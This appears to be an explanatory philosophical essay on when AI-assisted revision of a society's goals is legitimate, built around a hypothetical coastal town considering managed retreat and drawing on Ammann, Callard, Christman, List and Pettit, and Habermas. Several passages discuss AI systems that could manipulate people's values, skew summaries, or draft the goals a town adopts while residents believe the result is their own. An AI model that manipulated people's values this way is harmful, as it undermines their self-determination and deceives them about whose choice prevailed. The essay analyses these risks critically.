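# The legitimacy of AI systems that help societies revise their collective goals

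## What collective goals are and how AI enters their revision

A collective goal is an aim that a group adopts through some shared procedure and that guides its laws, budgets or plans. For example, a country may aim for full employment, or a village may aim to keep its school open. Groups also revise these goals, usually slowly. In the early 2000s, critics in the United States began to ask whether the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair to the elderly and whether they overlooked medical urgency. The rules took account of a patient's time on the waiting list and the years of life the patient stood to gain. Patients, experts and advocates debated the issue in public consultations, and the resulting formula weighs ten variables. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, admire this process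 but object that it took 20 years. They ask whether AI could make public deliberation faster and open it to more people.

AI systems already take part in revising collective goals. They sort and summarise people's opinions, answer questions, write compromise texts and sometimes argue back. When a society changes its goals with such help, its members can reasonably ask whether the choice was the society's own or the product of manipulation, which roughly means influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement.

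### A town that might stop defending every home

A hypothetical coastal town of 20,000 people has always aimed to defend every home from the sea. The water is rising and the walls cost more each decade, so the town is now considering planned retreat, which means giving up the most exposed streets on a schedule and moving the people who live there. The council has brought in an AI system to help.

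Real places face the same choice as this invented town. The British government's guidance *Shoreline management plans* describes 20 plans that cover the English coast up to 2105. Each stretch of coast gets one of four approaches: "hold the line", "advance the line", "managed realignment" (moving the shoreline in a controlled way) or "no active intervention". Groups of local authorities, the Environment Agency and others wrote the plans between 2006 and 2012, in consultation with local communities. An approach can change if new evidence shows that a different one would be more sustainable, and the Environment Agency reviews every proposed change.

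### What counts as revising a goal

Goal revision is a change in what a group aims at, not in how it pursues that aim. *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993), a study of British economic policy between 1970 and 1989, distinguishes three things that can change in a policy: its overarching goal, the instrument used to pursue the goal, and the setting of that instrument. If the goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the instrument might be an old-age pension, and the setting would be the level of benefit. Making the pension more generous changes the setting but not the goal. Similarly, a coastal town that aims to defend every home from the sea changes a setting when it raises its sea wall, and changes the instrument when it replaces the wall with a bank of shingle. It revises its goal only when it stops aiming to defend every home.

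Goals and means are harder to separate than this suggests, because one body's goal can be another's means. Moving a stretch of coast from "hold the line" to "managed realignment" is a change of means for a national agency that wants to manage flood risk sustainably, but the people living behind the wall lose their goal. If an AI system describes retreat to those residents as a technical adjustment, its description reflects the agency's point of view.

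Hall also argued that expertise alone can rarely settle a change of goals. Rival camps have different accounts of how the world works, so they often cannot agree on what data would settle their dispute. The outcome then depends partly on whom politicians treat as an authority. Residents may come to treat an AI system as an authority too, which is one reason to examine such a system closely.

Changing a factual belief is different from changing a goal. If the town learns that its wall will fail ten years early and brings the repairs forward, it has changed a belief and kept its goal. The same news might instead lead the town to give up on defending every home, which would change its goal but not necessarily the residents' values. They may still want safety for their families but have learned that the wall cannot provide it.

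The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives a smaller example. A person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe fluoride prevents cavities may lose that preference if they stop believing this. The entry makes the distinction precise with a 1977 model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Let $u(w)$ be how good a person finds a fully specified state of the world $w$. The desirability of an option $X$, written $U(X)$, is the average of $u$ over all the worlds in which $X$ holds, weighted by how probable the person thinks each world is. When the person learns a fact $A$, the desirability of $X$ becomes $U(A \cap X)$, which averages only over the worlds in which both $A$ and $X$ hold. Learning $A$ can therefore change how the person ranks the options without changing $u$.

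A value change is a change in what a person or group holds to be worth wanting, rather than in their factual beliefs. In Jeffrey's terms, it is a change in $u$ itself. For example, residents undergo a value change when they come to care more about staying together as a community than about keeping each house. Philosophers still dispute whether fundamental preferences ever change or whether only information does. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) argue in *Preference Change* that these preferences sometimes do change. A change in values can be hard for an observer to distinguish from a change in beliefs, since both may lead to the same vote.

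A shift in the polls does not revise a collective goal either. Suppose support for retreat rises from 40 to 55 per cent after a bad winter. The town still plans and budgets to defend every home until it adopts a new aim through some procedure. The procedure is more than a formality, because adding up what individuals want does not yet produce something they want as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) gives the case of two people who each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. It does not follow that they intend to visit it together, even if each knows of the other's plan.

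The procedure can even produce a conclusion that no member holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example from work by the philosopher Philip Pettit and others, in which three colleagues must decide whether to take the train from the airport. They agree to take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough.

| | Colleague A | Colleague B | Colleague C | Majority |
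|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe enough? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it quick enough? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it scenic enough? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we take it? | No | No | No | No |

The group rejects the train three to nothing in a direct vote, but takes it if members vote on the three conditions and the group follows those answers. Both results come from honest votes, counted correctly. So whoever designs the procedure, which now includes software designers, influences which goal the group adopts.

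### Legitimacy, and the belief in it

A decision or change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not its content is good. Pettit makes a similar distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). He holds that a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. Either can exist without the other. Other philosophers link justice and legitimacy more closely. John Rawls held that legitimate institutions may be unjust but that just institutions are always legitimate, and some theorists make legitimacy depend in part on the quality of what gets decided. Defining legitimacy by how a change came about therefore takes a side in this debate, but it isolates the question that AI raises most sharply, which is whether the process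 of change was acceptable.

The Welsh village of Fairbourne shows why the separation is useful. Gwynedd council planned to abandon the village's sea defences in 2054. According to The Independent's *Fairbourne residents may have to pay £6,000 towards the demolition*, the 850 or so residents first learned of this from a BBC Wales television programme in 2014. Retreat may well be the right policy there, but a resident could accept that and still object to how residents learned of the decision.

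Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision came about in an acceptable way, and the belief can be mistaken. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for the belief itself, because he wanted to explain why people obey. His usage is of little help in judging whether the belief is correct, and with AI systems there is some reason to doubt it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, report experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which participants felt better represented, and thought the procedure fairer, when a platform ordered comments from views like their own to views unlike them. That order may be a sensible way to run a discussion,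 but it also means that a designer can raise perceived legitimacy just by rearranging comments.

### Five roles for an AI system

Many of the systems now entering public deliberation are language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce and interpret text. The model first learns to predict the next word. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how it behaves. Typically, people rate or rank several answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. These people's preferences therefore influence the leanings a model has when it is used in public deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues cite findings that post-training builds in the perspectives of raters who come disproportionately from Western, educated and rich populations, and that the values models express are closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European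 countries.

How much influence those leanings can have depends on the role the town gives the system. The five roles below are ordered from least to most influential.

1. Mapping opinions. Residents write short statements about the seafront and vote on one another's. Software then groups the people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree, as the open-source platform Polis does. Every sentence on the map comes from a resident.
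2. Summarising opinions. A language model condenses thousands of comments into a few pages for the council. The wording is now the model's, and so is the selection. Zhu and colleagues (2025), whom Enríquez and colleagues cite, found that such summaries underrepresent minority views and vary with the order of the input.
3. Supplying information. Residents ask what the flood maps mean, what a new wall would cost or how other towns have managed a retreat. The answers bring in material that no resident contributed.
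4. Drafting agreements. An AI mediator takes in participants' opinions and returns statements meant to express common ground. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known example. The town might end up adopting a sentence that nobody in it wrote.
5. Arguing for a position or standing in for the citizen. The system tries to convince residents that retreat is right, or it predicts how each of them would judge the plan and feeds the predictions into the decision. Researchers have explored both.

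The share of the new goal's content that can originate in the system grows as its role moves from mapping to arguing. Enríquez and colleagues similarly distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written from AI that generates consensus statements. They argue that the first supports deliberation and the second risks replacing it. Tessler and colleagues are more hopeful about drafting, in part because participants vote on their mediator's statements and criticise them. The disagreement is about how far the right to reject a text makes up for not having written it.

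Other lists divide the uses of AI in deliberation differently. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists moderation, translation, summarisation, help with writing, and facilitation. *Agora* (2026) cites McKinney's count of eleven possible uses in citizens' assemblies, groups chosen by lot that hear evidence and make recommendations. Several of these uses concern how people talk to each other and can leave the substance of the discussion unchanged. In a study that Enríquez and colleagues describe, Argyle and colleagues (2023) had a language model suggest rephrasings during partisan discussions. Mutual understanding improved, but attitudes to policy did not change.

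The order of the five roles is a rule of thumb. A summary that omits the fishermen's objections may affect the outcome more than a draft agreement that residents read closely and reject.

### The dilemma

A system that serves only the town's present goals may keep them from changing, while one that helps the town revise its goals may end up determining the new ones. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* addresses both risks for values in general, stating that AI systems should neither change values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change.

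The town could do without the system, but the kidney rules took 20 years to change, and the town may have less time than that before the sea forces a decision. Enríquez and colleagues add that the alternative to purpose-built systems is leaving public argument to platforms designed for engagement, which hardly counts as self-government either.

If the town does use a system, the obvious instruction is to give people what they want. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose this for all of humanity. They want powerful institutions and AI systems to act on "the will of humanity", which they define as the set of every person's final, deliberate preferences across all possible futures. They represent it as a matrix with one row per person at a time $t$. Reaching a single decision requires a rule for combining the rows, and they take no firm position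 on which rule is right. They argue that any other target would risk suppressing people's power to pursue the future they want.

The trouble is that the town is reconsidering what it wants at time $t$. A system that takes "defend every home" as given will price new walls, rank the repairs and treat each question about the seafront as a question about defence. Hall thought that the frameworks behind policy are influential because people take so much of them for granted, including their vocabulary. A model that has learned from the town's old plans and minutes will reproduce that vocabulary, and retreat may never come up. Konya and colleagues' matrix carries a date, so a later reading can replace an earlier one, but two readings ten years apart show only that the town's will has changed, not whether it changed in an acceptable way.

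So the town might ask for a system that helps it reconsider its goals. If it retreats, it could aim to keep its people together on higher ground, get each household the best price, or turn the shore back into marsh. A majority might accept any of these goals if it were presented first and worded well. A system that selects which goals to explain and then drafts the statement people vote on could determine which one the town adopts, and residents might still sincerely describe the result as their own.

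## Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

Whether a changed goal is still one's own is easier to examine in a single person than in a town, where votes must be counted and a minority can be outvoted. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann addresses the question for individuals. She starts from three premises: people's values are malleable, some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. On this basis, she warns against both causing illegitimate change and preventing legitimate change.

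### The three premises

Ammann describes several ways in which values can change. Anna stops eating meat because she has come to think that animals matter morally, so a new value replaces an old one. Bob has always prized courage and comes to prize compassion as well. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and later decides that it also rules out misleading people in other ways. Ammann insists that each of them could have gone a different way, because an inevitable change might only be the development of a value the person already had. A child's hatred of violence, for example, does not determine whether the child will become a pacifist or come to believe in a strong state that keeps the peace by force.

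Her main argument for malleability is that nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world. People keep encountering things they have never had to value before, such as reliable contraception when it first arrived, and have to form some attitude to them.

A sceptic can redescribe all of this as learning, no different from the case of the fluoride toothpaste. Perhaps a man who comes to love poetry valued pleasure throughout and has just found a new source of it. In Jeffrey's terms, his $u$ stayed the same and he learned a fact. Ammann replies that one can always posit a deeper value of this kind, and that a theory that fits every change predicts none of them. Knowing that a man seeks pleasure does not let us predict whether he will take to jazz. This is a good reason to find the sceptic's theory unhelpful, though it does not show that the theory is false. The dispute matters little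 here, because a woman whom a cult brings to love jazz has a complaint whether the cult changed her deepest values or only what gives her pleasure.

Ammann treats the premise about AI as straightforward. What people come to value depends on the information they meet and on how they reflect, and AI systems can influence both as tutors, assistants or recommenders. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) later proposed AI assistants that can distinguish legitimate support from manipulative persuasion, though doing this reliably will take significant research. Such an assistant would need a criterion for telling the two apart, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not.

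### Three people who come to love jazz

Jazz bores Daniel. He once slept through part of a concert he went to with a friend who loves it. But he suspects he is missing something valuable, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to concentrate, but over time the music starts to sound different, and eventually he appreciates it as deeply as his friend does.

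Elsa does not care for jazz either. She joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses elaborate psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make all its members love it. Elsa comes to love it too.

Finley has no particular attitude to jazz. A recommender system, the software that chooses what a video platform shows next, leads Finley to watch many videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

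The difference between Daniel and Elsa lies in what happened after they became involved. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any point, whereas the cult used methods that undermined the abilities Elsa would have needed to leave. Final values, outside influence and initial consent don't explain the difference, because all three people end up with the same value, Daniel's friend influenced him, and Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely. Ammann therefore proposes that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how far the person determines the process and can still course-correct, meaning slow, stop or redirect the change while it is under way.

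The criterion allows for degrees, and Ammann judges Finley's case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app on any evening. But Finley never set out to discover anything, the platform chose the videos largely for commercial reasons, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing. The case also suggests that being free to leave is not enough for course-correction, because that freedom is of little use to someone who never stops to consider whether to leave.

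Ammann offers this as a starting point. She wants to test it on parenting and education, where adults shape the values of children who cannot yet determine much for themselves.

### Why neither the old values nor the new can judge

Asking whether the change was a good one may be no simpler, because the answer depends on which of Elsa's values we judge it by. She used to be indifferent to jazz and is now devoted to it, and it is hard to see why either her old values or her new ones should decide the answer.

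The philosopher L. A. Paul has made this problem well known, and in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) illustrates it with a case in which Dracula invites a person to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted are delighted with their new lives, but explain that only a vampire can understand why. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have known without having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences. A transformative experience does both, and Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Someone who tries to decide whether to have a child by imagining life as a parent does not know what that life will be like, and does not yet have the preferences they will have as a parent. Asking the vampires does not solve the problem because, as Paul points out, the bite may have twisted their desires.

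Critics reply that people can know more in advance than this. Elizabeth Harman, for example, argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like (reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*). Even if she is right, better information does not settle which preferences should count when a person knows their preferences will change.

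Richard Pettigrew tries to give every self a say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like the members of a group whose preferences have to be combined. In its simplest form the idea is that a person should choose the option $X$ with the highest value of

$$V(X) = \sum_t w_t\, U_t(X)$$

where $U_t(X)$ is how desirable the self at time $t$ finds $X$, and $w_t$ is the weight of that self. Paul objects that this makes one's future self into a third party, and that it assumes one can compare strengths of preference across very different selves.

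Pettigrew meant his formula as a guide to rational choice. As a test of legitimacy, it would have the further flaw of giving higher scores to conversions that happen earlier and last longer. Suppose that Elsa joins the cult at 30 and lives to 80, and that each year of her life has equal weight. Her self in each year before she joins values life in the cult at −1, her self in each year afterwards values it at +1, and all of these selves value life outside at 0. Joining then scores −30 + 50 = 20, and staying out scores 0. If the cult recruited her at 20, joining would score −20 + 60 = 40.

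Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, explains why a person's old values cannot simply justify new ones. She adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, the person has only worked out the consequences of those values. If it does not follow, it came by accident or from outside, and the person did not bring about the change. For example, a man who hates exercise learns that his health requires it. He could start exercising or give up on health. If he starts exercising because he cared more about health all along, his old values decided the matter. If nothing in his old values decided it, he changed by luck.

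Callard escapes the dilemma by rejecting one of its assumptions, that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. She describes aspiration, in which a person has an inkling of a value and works towards grasping it fully. Daniel's present desires, for example, cause him to go to concerts, so no later event causes an earlier one, but whether his efforts succeed depends on what a person who really appreciates jazz would hear. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls an aspiring person's reasons proleptic, because the person knows that their appreciation is still defective and wants to improve it.

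Aspirants rely heavily on teachers, friends and mentors. Callard compares good help to a hand that steadies a child's bicycle and gives less support as the child learns to balance. This is a useful addition to Ammann's criterion because a helper who makes the learner increasingly dependent is not giving this kind of help, even if the learner is free to leave.

The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's learners are oddly joyless, because they respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Perhaps Daniel enjoyed a few tunes and wanted more. That would be a bigger problem for Callard's theory of reasons than for Ammann, who could still point out that Daniel chose to go on and was free to stop.

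A more serious worry is that the later self is a poor judge of the change after manipulation. A lover of classical music may look back and think "this was what I was after all along", and Elsa may think the same about the cult. Callard can rightly answer that Elsa did not do the work of changing herself, but then legitimacy again depends on the process of change rather than on the later self's standards.

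### Approval as a test

A natural alternative is to call a change legitimate if the person approves of it. Whether a change is legitimate then depends on when they approve and how much they know at the time.

Requiring approval in advance would give Elsa some protection if the cult had to disclose its methods, but it would also rule out much honest persuasion. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who stands to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. If changes to his values were legitimate only with his prior approval, even a very good argument could not legitimately change his mind at any time in the next forty years.

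Later approval has the opposite defect, because a thorough manipulator secures it too. Elsa, for example, is glad that she joined. Later approval can also be uninformative when nobody has been manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses parents who must decide, usually before their deaf child is three, whether the child should have a cochlear implant. One choice leads towards a hearing community and the other towards a deaf one, and each has goods that the other lacks. The grown child may be glad of either choice, so the child's approval cannot show that the parents chose correctly.

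Requiring approval to be consistent or well informed does not rule out manipulation. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, observes that brainwashers could condition a woman so severely that she builds her whole life around their directives, and her desires would then be perfectly consistent. Robert Young had suggested asking whether people still identify with a desire after learning how they acquired it. Christman replies that severe enough conditioning could produce an endorsement that survives even this discovery.

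Manufactured endorsement also complicates attempts to measure the influence of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, uses a category called "value judgment distortion". Its instructions exclude "genuine moral learning", in which users reflect on the AI's perspective, integrate it thoughtfully and feel that the new view authentically represents their values. Without some exclusion of this kind, every change of mind would count as distortion, and requiring reflection also helps. But successful manipulation also leaves people feeling that their new view is authentically theirs, so a count based on these instructions may miss the cases where the influence was most complete.

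The remaining option is the approval of an idealised self, who knows all the relevant facts and makes no errors in reasoning. Versions of this idea are common. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices without removing options, by arguing that they make people better off "as judged by themselves". Some writers on AI safety appeal to "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

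However, a perfectly informed Elsa might well have wanted to love jazz. The cult's drugs would then pass the test, because it requires only that the idealised Elsa approve of the outcome. If she must also approve of the process, she needs a standard for judging it, and the test was supposed to supply that standard. Ammann also doubts that each person has a single coherent idealised self. The child who hated violence might, on full reflection, have become either the pacifist or the defender of a strong state.

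### Higher-order desires, history and sour grapes

Harry Frankfurt tried to find the difference in the structure of a person's will. In a 1971 paper he distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it, while a willing addict approves of the craving. In Frankfurt's account, a person has free will when they can make the desires they act on match the desires they want to act on.

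Elsa is also a counterexample to Frankfurt's account. The cult can give her both a love of jazz and the wish to love it, so the day after her conversion her desires may have the same structure as Daniel's. Examining their present desires would then not tell them apart. Frankfurt's account also fits Daniel badly while he is still learning because, as Callard notes, an aspirant neither fully identifies with the new outlook nor feels alienated from it.

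If the present state of a person's desires cannot settle the matter, their history might. Quante (2012), in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*, describes how Christman started from the theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin and added the process by which people acquire their desires. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that resulted. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

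1. they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted had they attended;
2. this lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman's test is a clear improvement. Daniel passes, and Elsa fails because drugs and coercive techniques inhibit self-reflection. Like Ammann's criterion, the test focuses on process and does not restrict what people may value. But it can give the wrong answer about people who learn against their will. For example, a man who despises a group of newcomers to his town might have to work alongside them. He is annoyed to notice that he is beginning to like them, and he tries for a year to suppress the feeling but fails. Because he attended to the change and resisted it, his new goodwill would not count as autonomous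 under Christman's test. Ammann's criterion is more favorable to him because he could have changed jobs or kept to himself, although he did not exactly steer the process either.

The condition about self-reflection also leaves a gap. A cult could shape its members' values without drugs by choosing their books, friends and topics of conversation. The members might reflect a good deal, but only on what the cult had supplied. To decide whether this inhibits their self-reflection, we would largely have to decide whether it is legitimate. Mele also notes that the rationality condition covers only past reflection, and adds that Christman told him he also wanted to require some rationality in the present.

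Other distortions occur without a manipulator. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences adaptive when they adjust to what is available without the person noticing. A woman whose society bars her from university may conclude that study never interested her. She may feel no wish to resist, but her preference seems to be a poor guide to what she would choose for herself.

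Rejecting every preference that follows a loss of options would be too strict. Callard mentions couples who could not picture a future without children, discover that they are infertile, and struggle past their sadness to embrace a life without them. It would be strange to call their new preferences illegitimate. Elster himself separates unnoticed adaptation from deliberate efforts to reshape one's own desires, and the couples' efforts are deliberate. His test is also too lenient on its own, since a cult can make someone love jazz without taking any other music away.

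### The bridge, the promise and the button

These comparisons favour Ammann's criterion, but they do not show that it is sufficient. A commenter on her argument suggested that some value changes may be like crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle risks injury. The person might endorse such a change beforehand, and their wiser self might endorse it too, although nobody could safely interrupt it. The commenter concluded that a change can be illegitimate and still acceptable.

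The objection matters because people make many choices that they cannot easily undo. Paul's examples include having a child and joining the military. If a change of value were legitimate only when people could stop at any moment, the changes that come with parenthood would not qualify. A partial answer is to let people correct course in stages before they commit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended approaching big decisions through reversible steps, such as living together before marrying. People who approach a change slowly, know how long they will be unable to stop and are free to turn back before they commit have determined a good deal about it. It also matters whether they cannot stop because of the nature of the change or because somebody is preventing them.

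Ammann granted that the example is somewhat persuasive. People are sometimes better off if they commit themselves to continuing for a time. This is called precommitment, and the usual example is giving up smoking. A smoker who resolves to quit expects cravings to distort their judgement, so they commit in advance not to reconsider when a craving comes. Callard accepts that this resolution has authority over the later self because the smoker made it under better conditions for judging, but she denies that the earlier self has this advantage when the change concerns basic values. So a person may reasonably lock their cigarettes away, but has much less standing to commit themselves to loving jazz before they know what jazz is like. On this view, precommitment is a justified exception to course-correction only when there is reason to trust the earlier judgement over the later one, and it is safer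 when it has an end date.

Ammann herself raised the hardest case, a button that would magically make everyone in the world oppose war. Her criterion forbids pressing it unless it somehow works through a process that is legitimate for each person it changes. She admits that judging by legitimacy will sometimes mean missing good changes, but accepts this because she fears much worse results if people give the criterion up.

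Many readers will find that unacceptable, given the harm wars do. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, offers a way to describe what is wrong with the button while accepting that peace matters. He argues that people's authorship of their own lives gives them a right not to undergo transformative experiences, and he pairs it with the right to choose such experiences, which Farbod Akhlaghi defends. For instance, parents would wrong a strong student of seventeen by forcing him into university a year early, even if the change would make him happier. But Silver allows that morality may sometimes require people to forfeit this right. Pressing the button could then be justified in an emergency, even though it would still wrong the people it changes.

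A practical argument also supports Ammann's side. If opposing every war turned out to be a mistake, for example because some invader had escaped the button's effect, no one else would be left who could understand the objection. Course-correction protects people against errors in the values they are about to acquire, and a change that works on everyone at once removes the critics who might have noticed such an error.

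### What remains undecided for groups

All of these tests assume one person whose values change and who can be asked to stop or go on. A society's values need not change in that way. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, criticises the Simple Change Model, in which most individuals give up one set of values and adopt another. He argues that during the sexual revolution in the United States, the values of many African Americans and evangelicals changed in different ways from the shift towards sexual freedom that the usual story describes. Values can also emerge with a new generation. Teenagers who went online in the 1990s came to care about open access without giving up any earlier value, while their parents did not understand computers.

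A society can therefore come to value something new because younger people replace older ones, even if hardly any of its members change their minds. Under Christman's conditions and Ammann's criterion, no individual's values would have changed illegitimately, but the older generation might still object that it had no say.

Self-determination is just as hard to apply to a society. Suppose most residents of the coastal town come to care more about staying together than about keeping each house, and each of them changes as freely as Daniel came to jazz. The families on the lowest street have not changed their values. They can stop attending the meetings, but the retreat will continue, and they cannot reverse it once the wall is gone. The criteria for persons do not settle whether the town can still course-correct as long as the majority could halt the plan, or only if those families could.

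## When a changed goal is a people's own

Individual autonomy does not guarantee collective self-determination. Even if every resident who votes for retreat came to support it freely, the council may have made the choice for the town by signing the contracts before the vote, counting only homeowners' votes, or putting retreat up against an alternative that nobody wanted. Conversely, a town can decide for itself even if some residents were misled, for example if a neighbour's lies deceived fifty of them but retreat won an open ballot by five thousand votes.

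### Three residents, two results

Part of the reason is what Pettit calls the discursive dilemma, the problem the three colleagues faced over the train from the airport. The town can face it too. Three residents agree that the town should retreat if it cannot hold the shore and can find new homes for everyone, and otherwise keep defending every home. They disagree about whether the two conditions are met.

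| | We cannot hold the shore | We can find new homes | We should retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resident 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Resident 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

An AI system that collects opinions on the two conditions will find a majority for each and report that the town's goal is retreat, but a system that collects opinions only on retreat will report that the town wants to defend every home. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List 2006) calls voting on the conditions the premise-based procedure and voting on the result the conclusion-based procedure. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin 2018) points out that the two methods always agree when there is only one judge, so tests designed for one person's values do not detect the problem.

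The conflict can also arise in large groups. Suppose each of the town's 20,000 residents has a 60 per cent chance of accepting each condition, independently of the other condition and of the other residents. About 12,000 people will accept each condition, but only about 7,200, or 36 per cent, will accept both. More generally, if this chance is $p$, the procedures will almost certainly conflict in a large group when $p > 0.5$ and $p^2 < 0.5$, which means $p$ is between 0.5 and about 0.71. If most people reject one of the conditions, the conflict almost disappears. Real neighbours influence each other, so List takes such calculations to show only that the dilemma deserves to be taken seriously, not that it is common.

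Better software cannot remove the problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, set out a theorem they had proved two years earlier about groups that judge connected propositions. No procedure can do all of the following:

- accept every combination of consistent individual judgments;
- give everyone equal weight;
- decide every proposition by the same rule, looking only at people's judgments on that proposition;
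- always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments.

The town has to give something up. It could vote on retreat alone and leave the reasons to each resident, or vote on the conditions and accept whatever follows. It could also require very large majorities, which would leave many questions undecided. Discussion might bring opinions close enough to remove the conflict, but there is no guarantee. Choosing among these options requires a view of what makes a decision the town's own, and political philosophers have proposed several.

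### Rousseau's general will

Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that a community has a general will, made up of what the wills of all its citizens have in common, and that a properly conducted vote can discover it. Each voter gives an opinion on what the general will is, and those who lose learn that they were mistaken. As David Estlund explains in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), this view is attractive because outvoted citizens can still "obey only themselves", since the law follows a will they share. But the vote will not reveal the general will if people use it to pursue private ends.

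This dismisses the complaint of the families on the lowest street too easily. They would have to conclude from the vote count that they had misunderstood what they, as citizens, really wanted. Estlund argues that no one should have to surrender their moral judgment in this way. The families can accept that they lost and still think the majority wrong. Also, if a decision is legitimate because it is correct, people who think it incorrect, who may be nearly half the town, have as much reason to call it illegitimate as the majority has to call it legitimate.

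An AI system built on Rousseau's view would have to ask residents what would be best for the town and keep their answers apart from what they want for their own houses. It would also have to protect the independence of their judgments. To defend Rousseau's idea of the general will, some modern writers rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters judge independently, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right. Twenty thousand residents who consult the same chatbot do not judge independently. If its erosion forecast is wrong, most of them may make the same mistake, so a large majority would be poor evidence that the town had found the right answer.

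Rousseau's assembly is also vulnerable to the discursive dilemma. It could vote on one question at a time and declare that the town cannot hold the shore, that it can find new homes, and that it will not retreat. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, reports that Pettit uses such cases against Rousseau's model of direct democracy. Ingham notes that some scholars instead take Rousseau's general will to be whatever an assembly of equals enacts as general laws.

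### Habermas and the agreement of everyone affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) argued that legitimacy comes from discussion. His discourse principle holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. His principle of democracy requires that all citizens be able to assent to laws in a process of discussion and legislation that is itself legally organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of the rules he had in mind for such discussions. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and no one may use coercion to stop them.

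Habermas also claimed that private and public autonomy presuppose each other. Private autonomy is the individual rights that leave people free to live as they choose, and public autonomy is citizens' shared power to make their own laws. Public autonomy needs private autonomy because people cannot deliberate freely without secure rights. For example, a tenant cannot speak freely against retreat if her landlord can evict her for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* adds that he included rights to basic living conditions, since formal freedoms are of little use to a starving person.

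Rights also depend on self-government, though this is less obvious. Kenneth Baynes explains in *Habermas's Case for Democracy* (2026) that abstract rights do not determine their own content. Everyone in the town may agree that a retreat must treat households equally, but this could mean paying the same sum for each house or finding everyone a home of the same standard. Habermas thought that the people concerned have to settle such questions by public argument. If he was right, the town is not governing itself if a majority strips the residents of the lowest street of their rights, but those residents cannot decide on their own what those rights require.

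The weak point in Habermas's account is the demand for agreement, although he did give bargaining, compromise and voting a place in politics. In *With Habermas against Habermas. Deliberation without Consensus*, Jezierska (2019) points out that he distinguished compromise, which people can accept for different reasons, from consensus, which has to rest on identical reasons. She argues that such a consensus would erase the differences that made discussion worthwhile, and proposes that people instead try to understand one another and then vote.

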